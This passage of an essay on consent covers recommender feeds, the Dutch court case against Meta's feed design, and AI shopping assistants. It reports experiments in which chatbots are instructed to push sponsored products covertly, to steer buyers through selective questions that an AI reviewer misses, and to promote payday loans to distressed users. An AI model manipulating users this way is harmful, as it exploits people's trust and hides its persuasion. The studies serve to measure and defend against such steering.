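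More recently, Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have tried to say which possible interferences we may ignore. In a traditional society where husbands control their wives, employers who learned that a particular man was kind might start to approach his wife. In San Francisco, learning this would change nothing, because people there already expect husbands not to interfere. We can therefore ignore the possibility that a San Francisco husband will become a tyrant, and his wife is free.

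Critics say that this still relies indirectly on probability, because news of a man's kindness makes no difference only where people already think interference unlikely. They also give the example of a man who could stop his wife from leaving the house. She is terminally ill and deeply depressed and has no wish to go out, and everyone knows this. News of his good intentions would change nobody's behaviour, but he still dominates her.

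Carter and Kramer seem to have the better explanation of why living under someone's power usually makes a person less free, since theirs doesn't imply that everyone is unfree. Their account is least convincing for the woman who sold herself into servitude. If it were certain that her owner would never give an order, their account would make her almost as free as anyone else, even though he could start giving orders tomorrow.

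The dispute may have little effect on policy. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) observes that the two views could agree about how free people are either because they describe the same thing or because they describe different things that occur together. In practice, the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress, as Kramer has argued.

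Legitimacy is also a separate question from freedom. Suppose a former landlord has kept a key to your flat and will certainly never use it. Even if Carter and Kramer are right that the key does not make you less free, you can reasonably ask what entitles him to keep it, and your past agreement to rent the flat is not a good answer.

The two views call for different evidence. Someone who cares about likelihood would start with the kind employer's record, and might be reassured by twenty years without an unfair dismissal. But his staff may have spent those years taking care never to annoy him, much as the mayor of New Haven may have avoided proposing anything his commission would dislike. So a judge should also read the contract, ask the staff what they avoid saying or doing, and find out whether anyone has challenged one of his decisions and kept their job.

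## Judging consent to recommender feeds

A social media company sets its users' options, decides how to present them, and may also change what users want. This continues long after they sign up. The claim that users agreed to their feed is therefore about something that changes every time they open the app.

### How a recommender picks a few posts out of thousands

A recommender is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a user sees. It gathers candidates, such as new posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked. It then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, turns those predictions into a score, and shows the user the candidates with the highest scores.

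*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of response in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. People saw an average of 30 tweets each time they used Twitter, according to research the paper cites, so a post that scored poorly had little chance of reaching anyone.

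The company decides how much each type of response counts towards a post's score. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking her cousin's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 5 and 8 per cent. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.30 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.40 and the angry post scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.85. If they count equally, the photo scores higher, by 0.31 to 0.13. The company's weights reverse the order even though the user's likely responses stay the same.

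The user asked to see her cousin's posts by following her cousin, but she did not choose the other posts the feed considers or the weights it uses to rank them. IPPR, a British think tank, asked 1,000 people in February 2026 to categorize the top four posts in the feed they used most. Its report *Revealed* found twice as many posts from strangers as from friends and family.

A user who clicks on an angry post shows only that she preferred it to scrolling on. She has options outside her feed, such as searching for her cousin's page, but she may not know that her cousin has posted a new photo.

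### The Dutch case against Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people some control over this ranking. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes two of the rules in a complaint about YouTube. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as online behaviour. Article 27(3) requires a platform with several recommenders to let users switch at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" where the content appears. Article 25 bans designs that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

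Meta offered a chronological feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but hid it behind a logo, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), the Dutch digital rights group that sued the company. People who found the chronological feed lost direct access to their messages, and the app returned them to Meta's own feed the next time they opened it. Before the lawsuit, Bits of Freedom and three other groups, including the German organisation GFF (2025), complained to the Irish regulator that users couldn't make the chronological feed their default.

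On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Article 27 because the control was too hard to reach in several places, including Facebook's home page and the short videos on both platforms (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court also found that Meta had broken Article 25 because the automatic reset was a dark pattern.

DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains the court's reasoning about the reset. Someone who picks the chronological feed has probably thought about it, and does not decide to go back just by moving to another part of the app. The court thought that having to choose again every time would tire people out and interfere significantly with their autonomy. It is as if the partner in the earlier example returned the key to the sweet cupboard whenever the woman asked, but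 took it again each night.

But Meta's auditor, the accounting firm EY, found the control "directly and easily accessible" in its audits of both platforms, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The paper objects that audits like these overlook how people experience the controls. A reviewer who only checks that a button exists and works could easily miss a reset the next day.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the control easy to reach and to save each user's choice. If Meta failed, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The court did not decide whether removing functions from the chronological feed was also a dark pattern, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about that.

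Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) later gave it until 31 December, accepting that a quicker temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. The old design was therefore still in place for the Dutch election on 29 October, although the election was one reason the case had been urgent. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4 per cent of users, who had to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

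Shortly before the appeal hearing in January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act, though it still disagreed and planned to contest the finding in separate proceedings. That left mainly procedural questions, such as whether the case was urgent and whether two weeks had been long enough. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that the case was urgent and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million. The court also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small arrow beside the words "For you" was too obscure, because many apps use the same symbol for a menu.

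The appeal judgment therefore gives little guidance on what the Act requires of a feed. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

Dutch users of Instagram and Facebook can now choose between "For you" and "Following", and the apps remember their choice (Bits of Freedom, *Finally, the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook*, 2026). By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta was complying with every order but still disputed whether it had complied on time (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, 2026). The orders apply only in the Netherlands and do not require Meta to start anyone on the chronological feed.

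### How many people switch

There seems to be no public count of the Dutch users who switched. Bits of Freedom says that delighted users flooded it with messages, but people who didn't care had no reason to write. The European Commission may not know either, since in August 2025 it advertised for outside experts to help find out, among other things, how often people switch to a recommender without profiling.

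Evidence suggests that many people dislike profiling but few will turn it off. In a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61 per cent wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and 9 per cent were opposed, according to People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens*. The group campaigns against profiling and helped to commission the poll, so the wording may have favoured its side. In a 2023 experiment with American users of X (formerly Twitter), 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological feed when they joined.

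Optional controls can have much lower uptake. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. TikTok's managers initially required that new tools for limiting screen time reduce use of the app by no more than 5 per cent. A company that restricts its tools in this way can't cite low use of them as evidence that people are happy with how long they spend on the app.

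Even if few Dutch users have switched, the rest may not prefer Meta's feed. Meta could find out which feed users prefer by asking a random sample to pick one, with neither preselected.

### Whether feeds show people what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

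People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, and the ranked ones expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. Time spent is therefore poor evidence that people want the political content in their feeds.

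The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is unlike ordinary scrolling. But *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, also found a large gap. Feeds that followed people's stated preferences resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than a randomly ordered feed did.

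Giving people what they ask for can narrow the range of views they see. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person said they valued most, it was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. In the study of young adults, however, participants' own feeds contained about as many opposing views as the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, so people may have rejected the other side's tweets because few of those available were civil.

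People's stated preferences are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 people said they liked with the ones they clicked on. For 77 per cent of them, the most-clicked category was one they had listed. But the average overlap between the two lists (the number of categories on both divided by the number on either) was only 0.23. Someone who lists three categories and clicks on eight, with two in common, has an overlap of 2/9, or 0.22. She may have been glad to find many of the things she clicked on outside her list, and a feed that stuck to the list would have hidden them.

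Anyone judging consent to a feed should not treat clicks or survey answers as a full record of what users want. The low ratings for political tweets are still a good reason to doubt that users endorse that part of the feed, because the people who saw those tweets said they would rather see other tweets.

### Whether feeds change what people want

The best evidence comes from a field experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Some had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

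| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

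All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The true effects could be much smaller or larger than those in the table. For the Trump question, the plausible range is 0.8 to 10.2 points. Neither switch noticeably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had lasting effects because it led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This would also help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no change in political attitudes. But the people who started on the chronological feed were a minority, most of whom had turned down the default, so they may have reacted differently from everyone else.

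If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the company that sets the options has also influenced the fallback. A Dutch user who switches from "For you" to "Following" sees posts from accounts she chose to follow, but she may have chosen some of them because Meta's ranking showed them to her. If so, her chronological feed is a poor guide to what she would have wanted if Meta had never ranked anything for her.

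*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a narrower experiment, which changed how many politically hostile posts people saw on X. After one week, this had changed their feelings towards their political opponents by about as much as three years of ordinary polarisation. The researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded soon afterwards.

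Both experiments mostly measured opinions and feelings. Neither directly tested whether seeing more of a topic makes people want more of it, though the change in which accounts people followed on X comes close.

### How a feed can produce its own approval

A small model with invented numbers shows what could happen if exposure does increase people's taste for a topic. A new user clicks on 40 per cent of the gardening posts she sees and 20 per cent of the posts about political rows. Each month, the system shows her 400 posts, all on one of these topics. Her click rate for that topic then moves halfway towards a ceiling, which is 50 per cent for gardening and 80 per cent for politics:

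new rate = old rate + ½ × (ceiling − old rate)

Her click rate for the other topic stays the same.

| Month | Clicks if the feed is all gardening | Clicks if the feed is all politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 80 |
| 2 | 180 | 200 |
| 3 | 190 | 260 |
| 4 | 195 | 290 |
| Total | 725 | 830 |

A system that maximises clicks for the current month will always show her gardening content. One that maximises clicks over four months will show her politics from the start, getting 80 fewer clicks than the first system in the first month but 105 more over all four. No mixture of gardening months and politics months gets more clicks than that.

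A feed can move a user from gardening to politics without anyone planning it. Suppose a system that selects topics only by current click rates shows her politics for one month as an experiment. Her click rate for politics rises to 50 per cent while gardening stays at 40, so the system never returns to gardening.

Suppose a user sincerely says that she prefers whichever topic she clicks on more often. At the start she would have chosen gardening. After four months of a politics feed, she clicks on about 76 per cent of politics items and 40 per cent of gardening items, so she approves of her feed. Nobody has lied to her or hidden anything, and if the company offers her a gardening feed on a form that presents the choice fairly, she will turn it down.

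But if the system had shown her gardening, her rates would have been about 49 per cent for gardening and 20 per cent for politics, and she would have approved of that feed just as sincerely. Her approval is therefore not evidence that the system picked the better feed for her. She is like Elster's farm labourer, if he comes to like whichever place he is in.

The model doesn't show that the politics feed harmed her. She may have discovered that politics matters to her, as Holt discovered the value of raising a child. The model also leaves out boredom, which could make people tire of a topic they see every day. A company could test whether exposure shapes preferences by randomly giving new users one of two feeds, then asking each group which feed it would like. If each group prefers its own, exposure probably explains much of the approval. Approval counts for much more if both groups prefer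 the same feed.

### Benn and Lazar on power over groups

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that the main problem with what they call Automated Influence, which includes recommenders and targeted advertising, is the structure of power it creates. They accept that companies have deceived many people and that some have suffered serious harm, but they think critics pay too much attention to what these systems do to each user.

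Benn and Lazar begin with privacy. Suppose you can use a service and share all your data, use it and share as little as possible, or stay away. A company can train a model on data from perhaps a fifth of its users and then make accurate guesses about the rest from the little they can't avoid sharing. Once enough other people have shared everything, sharing less hardly protects you. Your only real alternative is to stay away, and Benn and Lazar think few people can reasonably be expected to give up the internet. They conclude that consent here does not change what companies may do.

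They also doubt that companies exploit individual users, because one person's data is nearly worthless. They compare it to a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle that has many duplicates of each piece and that somebody else must spend a fortune assembling. Trading a piece for free use of a search engine is not obviously a bad deal. But users as a group supply something extremely valuable, and they have no say in how the companies use the knowledge and power they gain from it.

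Benn and Lazar make the same kind of argument about manipulation. Any one recommendation or advertisement probably won't change what you do, and they think an attempt to manipulate you wrongs you less when it is unlikely to work. Across a population, though, small chances add up. If a change in ranking alters one vote in 200, it changes 50,000 votes in an electorate of ten million. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation" and object that it gives a few people so much influence over everyone else.

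The privacy argument is weaker for feeds than for the internet as a whole, since plenty of people live well without Instagram. The argument about groups is much stronger, because feeds also affect people whose consent nobody sought. A Dutch voter who has never used Instagram lives under a government that Instagram users helped to elect. Even if every user validly consented to the feed, they could not consent for her.

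But single acts still matter. When Meta reset a user's feed, it overrode her choice, and she could complain about that without any theory of power. The Dutch ruling fixed her problem by giving each user a lasting choice. If most people stay on "For you", the ruling will do little about the problem that worries Benn and Lazar, because Meta will still rank what most of the country sees.

They don't offer an easy solution. Controlling the companies seems to require a strong central authority, and they fear that giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse. Simpson raised a similar difficulty about any group powerful enough to protect people from domination.

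### Too much to sort, and free to leave

Defenders of recommenders point out that people couldn't sort through everything themselves. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, describes recommendation algorithms as a solution to information overload, and Benn and Lazar agree that we would be lost online without something like them. A chronological feed is also biased towards whoever posts most often. Someone who follows a thousand accounts may miss her cousin's photo because a newspaper posted forty times that afternoon.

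Recommenders reduce information overload, which is a good reason to let people use them, and many would presumably choose one. It is a weaker defence of the goals companies give them. Rathenau Instituut notes that platforms favour content that keeps people there longer and brings them back often. A recommender that looked for posts people would be glad to have seen would reduce the overload just as well.

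Defenders can add that anyone who dislikes a feed can close the app. This is a strong reply for someone who mainly watches videos by strangers, because she can find similar videos elsewhere. Leaving is much worse for someone whose sports club announces its matches only on Facebook, because she can't take the club with her and a rival platform doesn't help if nobody she knows uses it.

One proposal would let people stop using a platform's ranking without leaving the platform. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea of "middleware", independent services that would rank or filter a user's feed. A user could, for example, choose a filter from a group of universities that vouched for its sources. Competing filters would help with the overload and limit the platform's power, much as a rival proposer limits the school board's.

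*Recommended Selves* also notes that people often don't want to state their preferences, so many would probably keep the filter they were given. Whoever chose the default would then have much of the power that the platform has now. Even so, a user who became unhappy with her filter could replace it and keep her friends. The Dutch ruling gives users a small part of this freedom. They can leave Meta's ranking and still see posts from the people they follow, but Meta also runs the only alternative feed.

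## Judging consent to AI assistants that choose and buy for people

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to buy her headphones. The assistant searches an online marketplace, shows her one pair for $130 and asks whether to order it. She taps "yes", which permits the purchase, but nearly all the choosing happened before she saw anything.

### Two selections before the user's approval

The marketplace first decides which of its thousands of headphones appear in the search results, in what order, and which get a badge such as "Overall Pick". Sellers write the descriptions and may pay for a higher place. The assistant then picks one or two products to show the user. She may never see the best pair for her, either because the marketplace put it on page nine and the assistant didn't find it, or because the assistant found it and left it out.

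She could still search for herself, so she had all the options she had before. She also asked the assistant to narrow the list, as the home buyer asked her agent to. But she asked it to do so for her benefit, so her request doesn't cover narrowing the list to benefit a seller who pays the company behind the assistant.

The two selections can also make each other worse. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a marketplace with six sellers and a shopping agent. The agent was a formula that favored quality and low prices. Like real AI models in earlier tests, it also favored high positions, badges and persuasive descriptions. The marketplace and the sellers learned by trial and error what earned them the most.

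Buyers' average gain (the quality of what they got minus its price) fell by 37.1 per cent when both the marketplace and the sellers learned, compared with a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulative descriptions. It fell by 27 per cent when only the marketplace learned, and rose by 9.6 per cent when only the sellers did. Better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive listings tended to come from better sellers.

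The marketplace and the sellers never communicated, so a buyer who lost out would have no secret agreement to complain about. As with the school budget, each party controlled only part of the outcome. Affonso also tried fixed ranking rules and found that the sellers' tactics harmed buyers only when payment alone decided the ranking. Real markets are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, and the simulation assumes the agent's biases. Even so, the finding is a good reason to check how the marketplace ranks products before blaming the assistant or the sellers.

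### Chatbots that promote sponsored products

The best evidence about people comes from two experiments on choosing a book, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and registered their own plans and predictions in advance. Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books participants saw were sponsored. The software picked the sponsored ones at random, so on average they suited people no better than the rest.

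Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
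| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted was actually sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing are counted as zero.

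Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so putting those books first on the search page had little or no effect. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference either. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent, so at least 34 people in every hundred chose one because of the persuasion. The five models did not differ significantly.

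The chatbots rarely lied outright. They described sponsored books at greater length (by 67 words on average) and more enthusiastically, and gave the others flat descriptions or added warnings. Users were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the others, though this is only a correlation because the models picked their own tactics. The findings suggest that a user may have nothing as definite as a false claim to object to, since she is unlikely to notice that a book she would have loved got one dull sentence.

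Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study had enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points, so labels may help a little. But they don't help much, and a company can't cite them as proof that its users made up their own minds.

Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in exchange for the book they had picked, to check whether they valued it. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group.

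They conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. The swap is weak evidence for this, because around two thirds of each group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that most people didn't care much about any of the books. It also doesn't show whether those who kept a sponsored book would have been happier with the one they would otherwise have chosen. The same doubt applied to the user who came to approve of her politics feed.

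The participants each made one low-stakes choice and spent none of their own money, so the effect might be smaller when people spend their own money on something like a washing machine. It might also be larger, because a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them.

A user who saw the warning, understood it and still wanted the book gave valid consent to the purchase. The case is different when the company tells its chatbot to hide the promotion, because the company is then controlling the decision by withholding what it knows, like the osteopath who kept quiet about the danger. The stakes may be very low when someone buys a novel, but if the same chatbot sold a pension or a loan, a court would have good reason to let the customer out of the contract.

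### What steers an assistant that has no sponsor

An assistant can also choose badly when nobody has told it to promote anything. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed AI agents eight products in two rows of four. They asked each agent to buy one product for a typical person, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and badges. The table shows how each change would affect a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10 per cent of the time.

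| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were less inclined to choose products labeled as advertisements, which is sensible. But they strongly favored products with a badge that the marketplace awards. A marketplace that wanted to sell these agents a particular product could give it the badge instead of advertising it.

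All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to buy a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top. Someone who had tried the assistant, liked its purchases and given it her card would not have known that it now chose differently.

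*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller models. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, the leading models picked each about equally often. But the agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. A seller that answered first got 10 to 30 times as much business as one that answered third.

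A rival proposal is one of the best protections against the party that sets the options, but this protection is weaker when an agent accepts the first proposal it receives. A voter can't benefit from an offer of a smaller school budget if her agent has already accepted the larger one.

Giving the agents more choice also left customers worse off. In one of the restaurant markets, raising the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (with its reasoning limited) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. A company that advertises whole-market search has therefore not shown that its users benefit from it.

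These figures measure how often an agent picked something, but not how much its habits cost the user. An agent that always takes the first of two identical products costs the user nothing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) measured the cost by showing models two closely matched products and raising the price of one until the model picked it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a statement that a product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9 per cent of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

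Being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent, or about $4 on the same pair, with the models that were highly sensitive to price. It was worth 14 per cent with GPT-4o mini, and over 80 per cent with two small models that hardly reacted to price. So with a good model, position is mostly a tie-breaker. This conclusion doesn't extend to the rush to accept a first offer, because the audit showed the model both products at once, whereas the agents in the simulated market often stopped before a second offer came.

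The models in these three studies mostly date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. Newer models did better on some tests: the latest ones in the mock shop almost never broke a simple instruction such as a spending limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly every manipulative description in the simulated market. Yet in some conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text, and found different weaknesses. An expert's recommendation was worth 19.8 per cent with GPT-4o and 1.5 per cent with Jev. Anyone judging a particular purchase therefore needs test results for the model version that made it.

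### Steering by the choice of questions

A company can influence the result through the questions its assistant asks before mentioning any product. For example, two pairs of headphones might have the same battery life, but one sounds better and the other is more comfortable. A buyer who cares mostly about sound asks the assistant for headphones, and it asks whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers "comfort", so it recommends the comfortable pair. The recommendation fits her answer, but the assistant never asked her about sound.

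*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, September 2026) tested this trick on 40 synthetic cases, each with two products and an invented buyer whose preferences were fixed in advance. The model GPT-6 Sol wrote the question. A separate recommender then saw the products and the buyer's answer, but not which product had a sponsor.

With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases. Telling the question-writer that the platform would profit from one product, while also telling it to stay helpful, did not change that share. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's raised the share to 70 per cent. Twelve of the 40 buyers got a worse product as a result, and none got a better one. A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same choices when given the same questions and answers.

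The buyers were imaginary, all the cases followed one template, and the harm appeared only under an explicit order to mislead. The test therefore shows that the trick can work, but not that any company uses it. Its most useful result is that checking a recommendation against the buyer's answer can miss the harm. An AI reviewer examined 20 of the misleading conversations and found the recommendation consistent with the buyer's answer in all of them, although five of those buyers had done noticeably worse than they could have. The answers did not show what the questions had left out, just as the vote did not show that the $50 million budget was missing from the ballot. The reviewer caught the problem only when it assessed whether the question had covered the important differences.

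Users can defend themselves against some steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated an experiment in which a travel site's hidden instructions tell its chatbot to favour certain airlines. A user asks for a flight to Mumbai, and the chatbot can recommend a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged 53 per cent.

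The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the chatbot to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1 per cent and zero. Rewriting the site's instructions to put the customer first lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 45 to 26 per cent.

The title overstates the table's effect. The request also told the chatbot how to decide, and a version that asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table did nearly as well, with rates of 2.4 and 6.5 per cent. Someone choosing a novel has no such simple rule to give the chatbot. Still, a table would probably have helped the buyer who wanted good sound, because she would have seen a column for something the assistant never asked about.

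Asking the chatbot for a table corrects the chatbot's selection of options but not the marketplace's earlier one. If the marketplace had left out the $500 flight, the chatbot's table would have been neutral but listed only expensive flights. The request also protects only people who know to make it, so a company can't argue that anyone who didn't ask for a table agreed to be steered.

Maier and colleagues identify one problem that neither informed users nor price-comparison sites would fix. They instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and then gave them a message from a user in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday loan in all of their 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The counts come from a keyword search, so they may include a few replies that warned against the lenders. The researchers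 argue that someone in such trouble is in no position to compare offers, and that only training the models to refuse would protect that person.

Like the kidney seller, the borrower has a very bad fallback, and he is also the person least able to check the advice. A lender who paid for that advice has taken advantage of the borrower's situation, even if every term of the loan is on the screen when he agrees.

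### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Many companies reply that their agents ask before doing anything important. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each command and file change, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In theory, this is the best form of consent, because the user sees a particular act before it happens and can refuse it.

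Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The New Haven commission that never vetoed a proposal may likewise have seen only proposals it liked. To find out whether people are really deciding, someone has to slip in a request they ought to refuse.

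Anthropic ran such a test. According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers faced a disguised dangerous command 1,053 times and stopped it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that checks each command automatically, stopped 89 per cent and did not get worse as the session went on.

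Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask. The figure for the classifier also leaves out any harmless commands it blocked. But the drop from 17 to 5 per cent is hard to explain unless people stop paying attention, and it fits the earlier finding that people click OK on almost any notice that interrupts them.

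The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Plans may contain more mistakes than routine commands do. Another likely reason is that a plan arrives once and describes the whole job, so the user can judge it. If so, her approval of one plan is better evidence of what she wants than her next fifty approvals of routine commands.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which the classifier checks commands, the default for individual and team subscribers. As with any default, a subscriber who never opened the settings has not decided to stop reviewing commands. She may well be safer, which is a defence of the default, but it doesn't show that she agreed to it.

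A user may instead deliberately turn the requests off, or tell a shopping agent to buy her groceries every week for up to $100. This blanket permission can be valid consent to acts that she never thinks about. A patient who agrees to an operation permits stitches that nobody described to her, and the shopper likewise permits the agent to buy one brand of milk over another. She doesn't permit it to sign her up for a paid membership for cheaper delivery, even if it would save her money and the total stays under $100. She asked for groceries, and a membership commits her to future payments.

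A user's blanket permission can cover each act within its purpose and limits, but it doesn't make each act her choice. If the agent buys an expensive brand of milk because the dairy paid for the recommendation, the company that runs the agent can't reply that she chose the milk. She chose to let the agent decide, assuming it would decide in her interest.

Companies are building systems to record the permissions users give AI agents. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google payment protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, in which agents pay using cryptographically signed "mandates". A signature is good evidence that the user authorised a payment and that nobody altered the terms, but it doesn't record which products the agent rejected or why.

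A more useful approval request would include some of that. Instead of asking only "Buy these headphones for $130?", the assistant could add that it looked at 12 of the 340 pairs on sale, that a pair with the same rating costs $95, and that the seller pays the assistant's owner a commission. This request takes longer to read, so it would soon become as tiresome as the short one if it appeared for every routine purchase. The assistant could save it for purchases that are unusually large, unlike anything the user has bought before, or hard to return, and give her a day to cancel the rest.

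### Whether people still govern their own choices

Suppose a company builds an assistant with none of these faults. It has no sponsor, compares every product and knows the user's habits well. Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, thinks governments should authorise or even require such assistants, which he calls "Choice Engines". In *Brave New World?* (2024), he argues that they could help people who lack information or who make predictable mistakes that leave them worse off later. For example, someone who buys a cheap fridge may overlook what it will cost to run. The engine could point this out to her and leave alone a buyer who had already worked out the running cost.

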